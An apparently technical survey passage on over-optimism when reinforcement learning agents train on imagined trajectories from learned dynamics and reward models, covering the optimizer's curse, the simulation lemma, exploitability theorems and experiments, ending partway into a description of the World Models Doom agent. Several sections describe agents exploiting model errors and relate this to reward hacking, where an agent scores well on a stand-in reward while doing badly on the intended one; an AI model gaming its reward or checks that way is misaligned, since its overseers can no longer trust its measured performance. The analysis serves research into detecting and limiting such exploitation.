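# Over-optimism when policies, rewards and preferences are learned from model-generated trajectories

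## Learning policies and rewards from imagined trajectories

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent, a program that chooses actions, improves its behaviour through trial, error and reward. The trials usually take place in the environment where the agent will work, or in a hand-built simulator of it. They can also take place in a dynamics model, often called a world model, which is a learned model that predicts the next state of the environment, or its probability distribution, from the current state and action. Running the agent's behaviour in the dynamics model produces sequences of states and actions called imagined trajectories, which the agent then learns from. People can also judge these trajectories, and the agent can learn what to aim for from their judgments. Both uses reduce the number of real trials needed, but errors in the dynamics model carry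 over into what the agent learns.

An agent in a maze might be three steps from its goal if it could walk through a wall, but twelve steps away by the open corridor. Its dynamics model was trained on thousands of steps across open floor, where "west" always moved the agent one cell west, and on hardly any steps against this wall. The model therefore predicts that "west" works here too. In imagined trajectories, the agent walks through the wall and reaches the goal in three steps, faster than by any route along the corridor, so the policy learns to go through the wall. In the real maze, the agent walks up to the wall and gets stuck there.

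*Mitigating Value Hallucination in Dyna-Style Planning via Multistep Predecessor Models* (Aminmansour, Jafferjee and colleagues, 2020) uses a maze similar to this one, a grid called Borderworld with a rim of cells that the agent can never enter. A neural network that has learned the effect of "west" elsewhere in the grid will probably predict moves into the rim. The agent has never been there, so its value estimates for those cells are arbitrary. If they happen to start high, the agent may come to prefer the rim to the goal.

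Model exploitation occurs when a policy scores well in the dynamics model by relying on the model's errors. *World Models* (2018) warned of this problem, and predicted and actual outcomes still differ in current systems. *Train An Imaginative Agent* (2026) documents agents whose model rated a plan a success although the plan failed when executed. In one Pacman game, the ghost caught the player at the seventeenth action, but the imagined trajectory continued for another seven states. Researchers still train policies on imagined trajectories. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) presents Dreamer 4, the first agent to obtain diamonds in Minecraft purely from a fixed dataset, without practicing in the game.

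### States, returns and the effective horizon

*Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) sets out the standard notation, with a state s (the agent's cell in the maze), an action a (a step in one of four directions) and a reward r(s, a). A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. The return of a policy, J(π), is the expected sum of its rewards, with the reward at step t multiplied by γ^t. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less.

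Suppose that reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, everything else gives 0, and γ is 0.9. The first step is not discounted, so reaching the goal on the third step is worth 0.9² = 0.81 and reaching it on the twelfth is worth 0.9¹¹ ≈ 0.31. Let Ĵ(π) be the return that the dynamics model predicts for a policy π, and J(π) the return that π earns in the real environment. For the policy that heads into the wall, Ĵ is 0.81 and J is 0. Over-optimism is the amount by which the chosen policy's predicted return exceeds its real return, which here is 0.81. The agent loses only 0.31 by choosing this policy, because the best return it could have earned was 0.31. Large over-optimism does not guarantee a large loss, and a large loss does not guarantee large over-optimism.

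With a discount factor of γ, an agent that receives a reward of 1 at every step forever has a return of 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1−γ). Researchers treat this number as the effective horizon, which is roughly the number of future steps that matter. It is 10 steps at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99. Small errors can accumulate over this horizon, so if a learned reward is off by at most 0.01 at each step, the return can be off by as much as 0.1 at γ = 0.9 and 1 at γ = 0.99.

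### From recorded steps to imagined ones

A dynamics model is fitted to recorded transitions, each consisting of a state, an action and the state that followed. *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2024) fits its model by maximum likelihood, choosing the model that makes the recorded next states as probable as possible. For a maze with a slippery floor and a model that is only a table, fitting means counting outcomes. If "west" from some cell moved the agent 80 times in 100 and left it in place 20 times, the fitted probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. Counting gives no estimate for a step that nobody tried, so people use neural networks, which generalise from similar cells. That generalisation also produced the hole in the wall.

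The principle is similar with video instead of grid cells. In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) trained a network to predict future frames from past frames and a sequence of actions, minimising the squared difference between predicted and recorded pixels. They measured the error over several future steps so that long imagined trajectories would stay coherent.

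To generate a trajectory, one picks a starting state, lets the policy choose an action, uses the model to generate the next state, and repeats from there. *Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Through Optimistic Thompson Sampling* (Bayrooti, Ek and Prorok, 2024) describes a common version of the loop. Each imagined trajectory branches off from a recorded state and runs for only a few steps, and the policy trains on these trajectories. The policy then acts in the real environment for an episode, and the model is refitted with the new data included. Offline reinforcement learning works from a fixed dataset, so it omits the real episode and the refitting.

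The trajectories stay short because, from the second step on, the model predicts from its own output, so errors compound. *Home Run* (2022) shows this in a simulated world of rooms and doors, where the model did not reliably retain the exact position of a door. Of three imagined five-step walks straight ahead, only one followed the correct dynamics. When planning seven steps ahead, the agent missed some real shortcuts.

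So a faulty model can hide a good route as well as invent one. Because training searches for the highest imagined return, it misses the hidden routes and selects the invented ones. A better policy also has to act differently from the policy that collected the recordings, so it chooses other actions and visits other states. This policy shift takes the agent to places where the model had little data to learn from.

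### Learning a reward from comparisons

A programmer can write the reward for the maze in one line, but nobody knows how to do that for scrambling an egg. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) give this example in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, where they learned rewards from people instead. Contractors watched two clips of the agent, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one, usually within three to five seconds. Each choice is a preference label. A reward model, a network that predicts how much a person values a state, step or trajectory, then learns to reproduce the choices.

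The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. If R(A) and R(B) are the summed rewards that the reward model assigns to clips A and B, then

P(A preferred to B) = exp(R(A)) / [exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))].

With R(A) = 2 and R(B) = 1, the predicted probability that the person chooses A is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72) ≈ 0.73. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the person's choice. The loss is 0.31 if the person picks A and 1.31 if they pick B, so training changes the network's parameters more when they pick B. Scores of 102 and 101 would also give 0.73, because only the difference counts. The Elo system in chess likewise predicts results from the difference between two players' ratings.

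People also choose the wrong clip by accident. When the scores differ by 10, the formula gives the worse clip about a 1 in 22,000 chance of being chosen, so a single careless click would have a very large effect on the fit. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that the person answers at random 10% of the time, which gives the worse clip at least a 5% chance.

The clips in that study showed real trajectories, recorded in the benchmark simulator that served as the environment. Pace and colleagues apply the same formula to whole trajectories generated by a dynamics model. Other researchers ask for other kinds of judgment. In *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019), the user marks each step as good, neutral or unsafe. Rahtz and colleagues had contractors draw a curve of how well things were going from moment to moment.

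### Why anyone would label events that never happened

The most obvious reason to learn from imagined trajectories is to avoid danger. As Rahtz and colleagues put it, an agent that learns only from its own experience has to drive the car off the cliff to learn not to. With a dynamics model, the agent can simulate the fall any number of times, and a person can label it as bad.

No hospital would let a half-trained policy choose doses in intensive care. Clinicians could compare records of past treatment, but those show only what earlier doctors did. Pace and colleagues therefore use simulated courses of treatment to ask about alternatives. Simulation can also reduce costs, since robots wear out and a dialogue system that learns by talking needs people to talk to.

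Reddy and colleagues add a reason concerning information. Two hypotheses about what the user wants may agree in every common situation and differ only in a rare one. Their example is the trolley problem, in which a driver must choose between letting several people come to harm and diverting the train towards one. Ordinary journeys will never reveal which principle the user holds, but a model can construct a case that would, whenever one is needed.

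### Three places where error enters

The dynamics model may be wrong about what happens, as with the wall. The reward model may be wrong about what people value. For example, if people tended to prefer clips with a green patch in view, it might have learned to reward the patch instead of the goal. The person may also misjudge a trajectory that could never occur.

*On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) bounds the gap between imagined and real return by a sum with separate terms for reward error and dynamics error. The largest reward error is multiplied by the effective horizon, 1/(1−γ). The largest dynamics error is multiplied by the same horizon and by a factor that grows with how sharply the next state, the reward and the policy respond to small changes in the state. Pace and colleagues prove a bound of similar form for learning from a fixed dataset. Its transition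 term shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of recorded steps, and its reward term in proportion to one over the square root of the number of preference labels, so adding labels does not reduce the transition term.

Neither bound has a term for the third kind of error. The proof by Pace and colleagues assumes that labels follow the Bradley-Terry formula with the true reward, however strange the trajectory looks. But three viewers might judge the clip in which the agent glides through the wall differently. One may take it for a glitch and mark it down. Another may assume there is a door. A third may judge the clip by its ending, which is good, and prefer it to the one in which the agent takes the long walk round. The third viewer's label favours walking into a wall, although the viewer has made no mistake about values.

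More labels would help only if the mistakes cancel out. Timor and colleagues show that reward noise with an average of zero does not change the expected direction of a standard policy update, so averaging over more trajectories reduces the damage. Averaging does not remove systematic bias, such as the bias that arises if most viewers misread an impossible clip in the same way.

Researchers have mainly responded by trying to keep the clips believable. Rahtz and colleagues note that people need high-quality imagined video to give meaningful feedback. Reddy and colleagues search for informative trajectories but add a term that favours likely ones. Without this term the user may find the clips incomprehensible, but weighting it too heavily keeps the search from reaching interesting cases. However, the learned trajectory model itself measures the likelihood, so the step through the wall passes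 as realistic if the model gives it a high probability.

### Optimism on purpose

Some methods are deliberately optimistic: the agent chooses uncertain options, assuming they may be good, in order to learn about them. Bayrooti and colleagues train their policy on imagined steps that are plausible under the model and lean towards high reward. They report much faster learning on simulated control tasks where rewards are sparse or good regions are hard to find. After this training, the agent acts in the real environment. If a prediction was overly optimistic, the next real trajectory shows the error, and the refitted model takes it into account.

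An agent can make the same overestimate whether it acts in the real environment or trains only on imagined trajectories, but real experience can correct it. When the maze agent acts in the real maze, it hits the wall, and the collision is added to its data. If it trains only on imagined trajectories, it never hits the wall, and further training reinforces its habit of walking west. Levine and colleagues make the general point that fresh data can correct accidental overestimates, which build up in offline training. For the same reason, the survey *Physical AI* (2026) still requires real or held-out interaction to evaluate a policy learned in imagination.

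Interacting with the real environment does not guarantee that an agent will recover from model errors either. Aminmansour and colleagues expect the agent in the small Borderworld environment to correct its model eventually, but they found lasting harm in several standard benchmark tasks.

Offline methods usually counter over-optimism with pessimism, which lowers the estimated value of behaviour whose outcome the model is unsure about. Pace and colleagues combine optimism and pessimism in one algorithm, which is optimistic when it chooses which imagined trajectories to show a person and pessimistic when it chooses the final policy. The person's answer can correct an over-optimistic estimate of the reward but not of the dynamics, because nobody has tried the imagined step in the real environment.

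### What the model does not know

Pessimistic methods need a measure of uncertainty, which has two sources. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the environment. On the slippery floor, "west" fails one time in five, and more recordings would not change that rate. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data, and more data could remove it. An untried door may or may not be locked, for example, and one attempt would settle the question. Only epistemic uncertainty indicates that the model's predictions may have no basis in the data.

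A common way to estimate uncertainty due to lack of data is to train several models separately and measure how much their predictions disagree. If five models all give the slip a probability near 0.2, the environment is random and the models have learned that. If two predict an open door and three a locked one, they lack data. This estimate can fail because models that share training data and generalise in the same way can make the same mistakes. Five networks that have all learned "west means one cell west" could agree perfectly and still be wrong about the wall.

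A model's stated probabilities can also be misleading. A model is calibrated if the events to which it gives a probability of 80% occur about 80% of the time. Levine and colleagues consider calibrated uncertainty very hard to get from deep networks, and they point out that offline learning needs it more than optimistic exploration does. Optimistic exploration can work as long as the range of possibilities includes the good ones, even if it also includes many bad ones. An offline learner has to know how far to trust each estimate, because it can't collect new data to check.

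## Proofs about why the best-looking policy is overvalued

Suppose ten policies for the maze all have a real return of 0.31, and a dynamics model estimates each return with an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation 0.1. Each estimate is unbiased, but the highest of the ten is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the true value, because the policy with the highest estimate tends to have a large positive error. The best-looking policy therefore has an estimated return of about 0.46 on average, while its real return is 0.31. With 100 such policies, the excess is 2.51 standard deviations and the highest estimate averages about 0.56. Picking the highest estimate doesn't lower the real return in this example, because all the policies are equally good.

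### The optimizer's curse

The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006. They calculated that when options are equally good and their estimates have independent normal errors, the highest estimate exceeds the true value on average by 0.56 standard deviations with two options, 0.85 with three and 1.03 with four. Each added option increases the excess by less.

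*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof of the curse that requires unbiased estimates but not normal errors or equally good options. Let A be the option with the highest true value and B the option with the highest estimate. B's true value is no higher than A's, and B's estimate is no lower than A's, so B's error (its estimate minus its true value) is at least as large as A's. Noise in the estimates does not change which option is A, so A's error averages zero, and B's error must therefore average zero or more.

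The optimizer's curse weakens when the options' true values differ, though less than Smith and Winkler first reported. With three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart, the best option gets the highest estimate 73% of the time. The 2006 paper gave the expected disappointment in this case as 0.22 standard deviations. In *Correction to: The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2007) attributed that figure to an error in their simulation and corrected it to 0.54. The expected disappointment falls to 0.07 only when the true values are three standard deviations apart.

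Shared errors also weaken the curse. Suppose two options are equally good, and each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by the same amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high three times in four, and the decision maker will choose an option with a high estimate. If the errors always agree, both estimates are too high half the time and too low half the time, so the average excess is zero. Policies tested in one dynamics model share many errors. A model that makes the whole floor too slippery lowers the estimates of all routes and gives none of them much advantage, whereas the hole in the wall raises only the estimates of policies that use it.

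In a sequence of decisions, the bias can enter many times. *The optimizer's curse* (Gelman, 2026) describes a decision tree in which chance determines the situation and the decision maker then picks the option with the highest estimated payoff. Each pick may be the best one available, but averaging the winning estimates over all situations overestimates the value of the whole tree. A planner likewise takes a maximum over estimates each time it picks the best-looking action in an imagined trajectory.

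### Why correct Bayesian estimates do not disappoint

Smith and Winkler proposed a remedy, which the essay *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* quotes at length. The decision maker starts with a prior, a probability distribution for the true values before seeing any estimates. They then use Bayes' rule to combine the prior with the estimates, and choose the option with the highest posterior mean, the average true value given the estimates.

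Suppose the real returns of policies are normally distributed around m with standard deviation τ, and the estimates add independent normal noise with standard deviation σ. For a policy with estimate V,

posterior mean = m + [τ² / (τ² + σ²)] × (V − m).

With m = 0.3 and both standard deviations at 0.1, an estimate of 0.5 has a posterior mean of 0.4. Half of the variance among estimates comes from noise, so the posterior mean is halfway between the estimate and m. If all policies are equally good, τ is 0 and every posterior mean equals m, which is correct for the ten policies above.

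Using posterior means removes the expected disappointment because they are averages given the estimates, which the decision maker knows. The raw estimates are unbiased only given the true values, which the decision maker doesn't know. By definition, each policy's real return equals its posterior mean on average, given all the estimates. The choice of policy depends only on those estimates, so it is fixed once they are known. The equality therefore also holds for the chosen policy, and its expected disappointment is zero.

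The correction can also change which option to choose. In a comment under the essay, a reader imagines ten boxes of gold coins. One is accurately labelled 50. The other nine have labels that can be off by as much as 20, and the highest of these reads 60. All nine hold 45 coins, so anyone who takes the box marked 60 gets five fewer coins than the accurately labelled box holds.

All of this requires the right prior and the right noise level, and Ben-Haim asks where one would get them. They are harder to get for a dynamics model than for gold coins, because the noise differs from policy to policy, and the policy that walks through the wall has a very large error that does not show in its imagined trajectory. Pessimistic methods make a rougher adjustment of the same kind, using ensemble disagreement or a similar measure in place of the unknown noise level.

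### Systematic errors survive a second opinion

If noise is the only problem, estimating the winner's value again with fresh data removes the over-optimism, because the luck that made it win doesn't carry over. For the ten maze policies, the second estimate would average 0.31. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) proves that this method can fail completely when the model has systematic errors.

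Their example has a single dose t between 0 and 1. The benefit rises linearly to its maximum at a dose t₀, then falls linearly to zero at t = 1. An analyst fits a straight line through the origin to unlimited data with doses chosen uniformly at random. The line's slope is (1 + t₀)/2 times the maximum benefit. If t₀ is 0.99, the line fits almost perfectly, with a mean squared error of about 0.003 times the squared maximum. But the line keeps rising after t₀, so the analyst picks t = 1 and expects 99.5% of the maximum benefit, when the actual benefit at that dose is zero.

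A second model trained on new data would fit the same line and so confirm the prediction. Accuracy on the recorded doses would not reveal the error either, because only one dose in a hundred lies in the region where the line is wrong, and the optimisation picks a dose from that region. Bastani and colleagues construct a second example in which the model family includes the true model. The error there comes from regularisation, which pulls estimates towards zero where data are scarce.

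They also simulated assigning refugees to cities in a setting where no policy could beat random assignment. The usual model-based evaluation still reported employment gains of around 60%. These are one-step decisions with no imagined trajectories, so the evaluation can fail without compounding errors, simply because the policy shifts towards decisions where the model is wrong.

### How one-step errors accumulate

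Over many steps, small errors can do what a large error does in one. The basic result is the simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh proved in 2002. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, state it for rewards between 0 and 1. Let ε_R be the largest error in the predicted reward. Let ε_T be the largest error in the next-state probabilities, adding up the absolute differences over all next states. Then for every policy and every starting state,

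|real return − imagined return| ≤ ε_R/(1−γ) + γε_T / [2(1−γ)²].

The reward term is a per-step error multiplied by the effective horizon. The transition term has two factors of the effective horizon because a move to the wrong state can affect all later reward, which is worth up to 1/(1−γ), and can happen at any of roughly 1/(1−γ) steps. The denominator includes a 2 because ε_T counts misplaced probability twice, once where it is missing and once where it is surplus. Half of ε_T, written δ below, is the share of probability that the model puts in the wrong place.

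If the rewards are exact and δ is 0.01, the lemma bounds the gap at 0.9 when γ = 0.9, where the highest possible return is 10. When γ = 0.99, the bound is 99 out of a possible 100, so it guarantees almost nothing.

Lobel and Parr show that the lemma overcounts. Its usual proof lets the model misplace another share of probability at every step, as if a trajectory that had already gone astray could go astray again. They instead track the share of probability on which the real and imagined trajectories still agree, which is at least (1−δ)^t after t steps. This leads to the bound

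|real return − imagined return| ≤ 1/(1−γ) − (1−ε_R) / [1−γ(1−δ)].

With exact rewards and δ = 0.01, the gap is at most 0.83 when γ = 0.9 and at most about 50 when γ = 0.99.

The same assumptions cannot give a smaller bound, because a simple case reaches this one. In this case, an agent starts in a cell that gives a reward of 1 at every step. The model predicts that the agent can stay there forever, for a return of 100 at γ = 0.99. In the real environment, the agent has a 1% chance at each step of slipping into a pit with no reward and no exit. This error of one percentage point per step makes the predicted return twice the real one, which is about 50.

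These bounds compare one policy in two environments. To find out how much an agent loses by training in the model, let π* be the policy that is really best and π̂ the one that is best in the model. Lobel and Parr use the fact that the model rates π̂ at least as highly as π* to show that

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ [J(π*) − Ĵ(π*)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)].

So the loss is at most the amount by which the model undervalues the best policy plus the amount by which it overvalues the chosen one. The simulation lemma bounds each of these errors, so the loss is at most twice that bound. In the maze, the model's estimate is correct for the corridor and 0.81 too high for the wall, and the agent loses 0.31.

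### A bound that includes policy shift

The simulation lemma uses the model's worst error anywhere, which nobody can read off a dataset. What people can measure is the average error on states like the recorded ones. Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, start from that average and add a charge for moving away from the data. In the notation used here, their bound is

J(π) ≥ Ĵ(π) − [2γr_max(ε_m + 2ε_π)/(1−γ)² + 4r_max ε_π/(1−γ)].

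Here r_max is the largest possible reward. The model error ε_m is the share of probability that the model misplaces, averaged over the states the data-collecting policy visits, at the time step where this average is largest. It can be estimated from held-out recordings. The policy shift ε_π is the largest share of probability that the new policy moves from some actions to others in any state, compared with the old policy.

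The term with the squared horizon covers trajectories that drift apart, either because the model mispredicts the next state or because the new policy acts differently. The other term covers the immediate difference in reward from choosing different actions. Policy shift is counted twice because the proof uses the old policy, for which there are data, as an intermediate step. It compares the old policy's real return first with the new policy's real return and then with the new policy's imagined return. Each comparison is between different policies, so each adds ε_π.

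If the new policy's imagined return exceeds the old policy's real return by more than the bracket, the new policy is certain to be better in reality. This condition is hard to meet. With γ = 0.9, rewards between 0 and 1, a model error of 0.01 and a policy shift of 0.05, the bracket is 21.8, although no return can exceed 10. Even without any policy shift, it is 1.8.

Janner and colleagues derive a second bound for short imagined trajectories of k steps that branch off from recorded states. Apart from a common factor, each extra step reduces the allowance for policy shift by at most ε_π/(1−γ) but adds (ε_m + 2ε_π)/(1−γ) for model error. The increase is always larger than the reduction, so Janner and colleagues acknowledge that, taken literally, the bound is best at k = 0, which means not using the model at all.

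That conclusion follows from assuming that the model gets worse as fast as the policy changes. If one can instead measure the model's error on the new policy's own states, ε_m′, an extra step improves the bound as long as γ^k ε_π is larger than ε_m′. With γ = 0.99, a policy shift ε_π of 0.05 and a measured error ε_m′ of 0.04, the best trajectory length is 23 steps. In experiments, Janner and colleagues found that model error grew more slowly than the original bound assumes, and that policies trained on short trajectories showed little exploitation of the model's errors.

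A shorter planning horizon also leaves fewer policies to select among. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Arumugam, Abel and colleagues, 2018) builds on a bound by Jiang and colleagues (2015) on the loss from planning in a learned model. The bound grows with the number of policies that could be optimal under some dynamics. When the discount factor γ is 0, only the immediate reward matters, so the same action is best whatever the dynamics are. As γ rises, more policies can be optimal, and the planner has more chances to pick one because of errors in the model. Arumugam and colleagues counted these policies in randomly generated environments and found that the number grew gradually with γ, so planning with a lower γ than the task specifies limits overfitting. Jiang and colleagues had found that intermediate values of γ worked best and that the best value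 rose as the model improved.

### Exploitation as a reversed ranking

All the bounds so far concern the size of an error. An agent that has to choose needs only the right order. A model that doubled every return would be badly over-optimistic and would still pick the best policy. Bhamidipaty and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, therefore define exploitation by rank. A dynamics model is exploitable, relative to the real environment, if there are two policies π and π′ in the set under consideration such that

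J(π) > J(π′) but Ĵ(π′) > Ĵ(π).

The maze has such a pair, because the corridor is really the better route but the model ranks the wall above it.

Their main theorem applies to any policy set that contains an open subset, meaning that the set includes some policy that gives every action a nonzero probability, along with all policies whose action probabilities differ slightly from that policy's. On such a set, every model is exploitable unless it ranks all the policies exactly as the real environment does, or unless either the model or the environment gives every policy the same return.

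At each policy, the proof compares the direction of change that raises the real return fastest with the direction that raises the imagined return fastest. In an environment with finitely many states and actions, both returns are ratios of polynomials in the action probabilities, so they change smoothly with the policy. If the two directions differ at some policy, some small change raises one return and lowers the other. A small step along that change and a small step in reverse then give two policies that the model ranks in the wrong order. If the directions agree throughout the open subset, they must agree everywhere because the returns are ratios of polynomials, and the model then ranks all policies correctly.

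Restricting the search to good policies does not help, because the set of policies whose return is within some small distance of the best also contains an open subset. The set of nearly deterministic policies does too.

The definition of model exploitation copies the 2022 definition of reward hacking by Skalse and colleagues, in which an agent scores well on a stand-in reward while doing badly on the intended one. In reward hacking, the dynamics are correct but the two reward functions rank policies differently. Bhamidipaty and colleagues prove that every case of model exploitation has a matching case of reward hacking. For any pair of policies that a faulty model misranks, some faulty reward misranks the same pair under the true dynamics. However, some cases of reward hacking have no matching case of model exploitation. For example, if the reward depends only on which of two buttons the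 agent presses, swapping the buttons' rewards reverses the ranking, but no error about the next state can do so.

The two problems also differ when there are only finitely many policies to choose from. Skalse and colleagues showed that, under mild conditions, a finite set always allows a stand-in reward that ranks policies differently from the true one but never reverses a pair, for example by treating some unequal policies as equal. Bhamidipaty and colleagues found no such guarantee for dynamics models. Having few candidate policies is therefore no protection in itself, since the problem in the maze example needs only two.

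Their counterexample for finite sets, however, is harmless. It has two states, each with one action that gives reward 1 and one that gives reward 0, and three policies. One policy always takes the rewarded action, one never does, and one does in only one state. These policies rank in the same order under any dynamics, so no model can rank them incorrectly. Finite sets can therefore be safe, but nobody knows a general condition that identifies the safe ones.

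### The safe horizon

Many reversals are too small to matter. Bhamidipaty and colleagues therefore also consider pairs for which the real environment prefers one policy by more than ε and the model prefers the other by more than ε. With rewards between 0 and 1, an ε of 1 is worth one step of full reward. Let δ again be the largest share of probability that the model misplaces for any state and action. No such pair exists if the effective horizon 1/(1−γ) is at most

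H(ε, δ) = [(1+ε) + √((1−ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2.

With ε = 1 and a model error of δ = 0.01, the square root is √400 = 20, and the safe horizon H is (2 + 20)/2 = 11 steps. If the model error is five times larger, at δ = 0.05, the square root is about 8.9 and H falls by half, to about 5.5 steps.

The proof uses Lobel and Parr's bound, B, on how far the model can shift the value of any policy. Suppose one policy is truly better than another by more than ε. For the model to rank it worse by more than ε, the shifts in the two policies' values must total more than 2ε. They total at most 2B, so this reversal is impossible when B ≤ ε. The bound is B = h − h/(1 + (h − 1)δ), where h is the effective horizon. For example, h = 11 and δ = 0.01 give B = 11 − 11/1.1 = 1.

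A rougher rule is that an effective horizon below √(ε/δ) is safe. For ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, the limit is 10 steps. Doubling the horizon requires cutting the model error to about a quarter. For an effective horizon of 100 steps and the same ε, the model may misplace only about 0.0001 of the probability at any state and action.

### What the exploitability results leave open

The main theorem proves that a misranked pair of policies exists, but not that training will end at the worse one. Both may be so poor that no learning algorithm would choose them, or their returns may differ only in the fifth decimal place. In the corollary about near-optimal policies, the possible harm is small by construction, although the result sounds more worrying. If every policy in the set is within 0.01 of the best, picking the wrong one lowers the return by at most 0.01.

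Bhamidipaty and colleagues compared their bound with the largest actual reversal in four small examples, each with three states and γ = 0.9:

| How the model ranks policies | Model error δ | Largest actual reversal | Reversal the bound allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 0.40 | 0 | 7.83 |
| In the true order | 0.14 | 0 | 5.58 |
| Some pairs reversed | 0.81 | 0.66 | 8.79 |
| Some pairs reversed | 0.64 | 4.35 | 8.52 |

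In the last two rows, the model with the larger error has a much smaller reversal, so δ does not reliably predict the damage in a particular case. Still, no formula that uses only ε and δ can improve on the safe-horizon formula, because the paper constructs an environment that reaches it exactly.

The larger practical difficulty is that δ is a worst case over all states and actions. In the maze, the model predicts with certainty that the agent will pass through the wall, but in reality it never does, so δ is 1 however accurate the model is on the open floor. With ε = 1, the safe horizon is then two steps. Measuring δ would require trying every action in every state many times, and with that much data there would be little need for the model to generalise.

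The proofs also assume finitely many states and actions, but a robot's joint angles vary continuously. A neural network policy with few parameters can't adjust its action probabilities independently in every state, so the policies it can represent may not contain an open subset. If they don't, the theorem doesn't apply.

### Errors in dynamics and reward together

In the exploitability theorem the reward is correct. The bound by Timor and colleagues allows for errors in both models, in environments with continuous states and deterministic dynamics. With ε_rew for the largest reward error and ε_dyn for the largest distance between the predicted and the real next state, it limits the gap in return to

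ε_rew/(1−γ) + ε_dyn × γL_r(1+L_π) / [(1−γ)(1−γL_f(1+L_π))].

The three constants L_f, L_r and L_π limit how much the next state, the reward and the chosen action can change when their inputs change by one unit. With γ = 0.9, L_f = 0.5 and the other two constants at 1, the weight on reward error is 10 and the weight on dynamics error is 180. Dynamics error has the larger weight because an error in the state carries over into later states, actions and rewards, while an error in the reward affects only one step.

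The bound holds only if γL_f(1+L_π) is below 1, so that the discounted effect of a small displacement shrinks at each step. This product is 0.9 in the example, but it would exceed 1 if L_f were 0.56 instead of 0.5. The condition excludes many systems in which small differences grow, such as a walking robot about to lose its balance. When the condition holds, the bound is usually loose. Timor and colleagues tested it on 525 simulated configurations. It held in all of them, but the median ratio of the bound to the actual gap was about 65.

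They then ask how to divide a fixed budget between transitions for the dynamics model and labels for the reward model. The budget is best spent when the last unit of money reduces the bound equally in both uses. If the dynamics error falls in proportion to N^(−α) and the reward error to N^(−β), where N is the number of samples of each kind, the best ratio of transitions to labels is

(α/β) × [γL_r(1+L_π)/(1−γL_f(1+L_π))] × (cost of a label / cost of a transition) × (dynamics error / reward error).

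In a synthetic control task, Timor and colleagues measured an α of 0.11 for the dynamics error and a β of 0.96 for the reward error. Ten times the data therefore cut the reward error by 89% but the dynamics error by only 22%, so the number of transitions should grow faster than the number of labels as the budget rises. The difference may arise because a reward is a single number while a next state consists of many. The exponents come from only one environment and one network design.

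The formula is better at predicting which way the budget split should shift than at predicting the split itself. It allocates more of the budget to labels when labels are cheaper or the horizon is shorter. But when Timor and colleagues inserted the worst-case constants, the predicted ratio was about 2,000 times too high at the median. Using measured sensitivities brought the prediction close to the true ratio, but measuring them requires evaluating the policy under many altered models, which may be impractical for large systems.

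### Why noise does less harm than bias

Reward noise that averages zero leaves the expected policy update unchanged and only adds scatter. Timor and colleagues calculate how much for REINFORCE, a standard training method that makes actions more likely in proportion to the return that followed them. If the noise is fresh and independent at each step, the variance it adds is at most

σ²HW² / [K(1−γ)²],

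where σ² is the variance of the noise, H the number of steps in a trajectory, K the number of trajectories in the average, and W² a measure of how strongly the policy's action probabilities respond to its parameters. A hundred times as many trajectories divide this bound by a hundred.

If the learned reward is systematically too high by b(s, a), each update also pushes the policy towards behaviour that collects more of b. The mean squared error of the update is then its variance divided by K, plus the squared size of that push, which does not shrink as K grows. The error does harm when b favours some behaviour over other behaviour. If b is the same at every step of a fixed-length trajectory, it does not push the policy in any direction, because every policy collects the same amount.

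This affects which labels to buy. If paying twice as much for the labels on a trajectory halves the variance of their noise, cheap and expensive labels are equally good for the same total budget. If the variance falls by less than half, it is better to buy many cheap labels. If it falls by more than half, it is better to buy a smaller number of expensive ones. The calculation leaves out bias, so it does not justify buying cheap labels that are all wrong in the same direction.

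Noise in the reward is harmless only if it is also drawn afresh each time. A trained reward model gives the same wrong score whenever the policy returns to the same state and action. Its errors may average zero over the recorded data, but a policy trained against it will spend more time where the errors are positive, so they no longer average zero over the states and actions it visits.

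## Experiments that compare imagined returns with real ones

Bounds on compounding error are usually too loose to predict the gap between imagined and real returns for a particular agent, so researchers also measure it. They train a policy in a dynamics model, run it many times in both the model and the real environment, and compare the average returns. In the experiments below, the real environment is a game or a benchmark simulator, where many trials are easy to run.

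Some researchers run the policy in the real environment, so that it reacts to the states it meets there. Others replay the actions from an imagined trajectory, which tests the model's predictions for those actions but gives the policy no chance to correct itself. For example, a driving policy might steer back after a small skid, while replayed steering commands would take the car off the road. Replaying can therefore show a larger gap between imagined and real returns than the policy would have in use.

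### Monsters that never fire

In *World Models*, David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained an agent to play Take Cover, a scenario in the video game Doom. The agent has to dodge fireballs that monsters shoot from the far side of a room. Its score is the number of time steps it survives, up to 2,100 (about a minute). An average above 750 over 100 games counts as solving the task.

Two networks were trained on 10,000 recorded games of random play. One compressed each frame into 64 numbers. The other, the dynamics model, predicted a probability distribution for the next 64 numbers and whether the agent would die. An evolutionary algorithm then trained a policy with only 1,088 parameters to survive longer, entirely inside the dynamics model.

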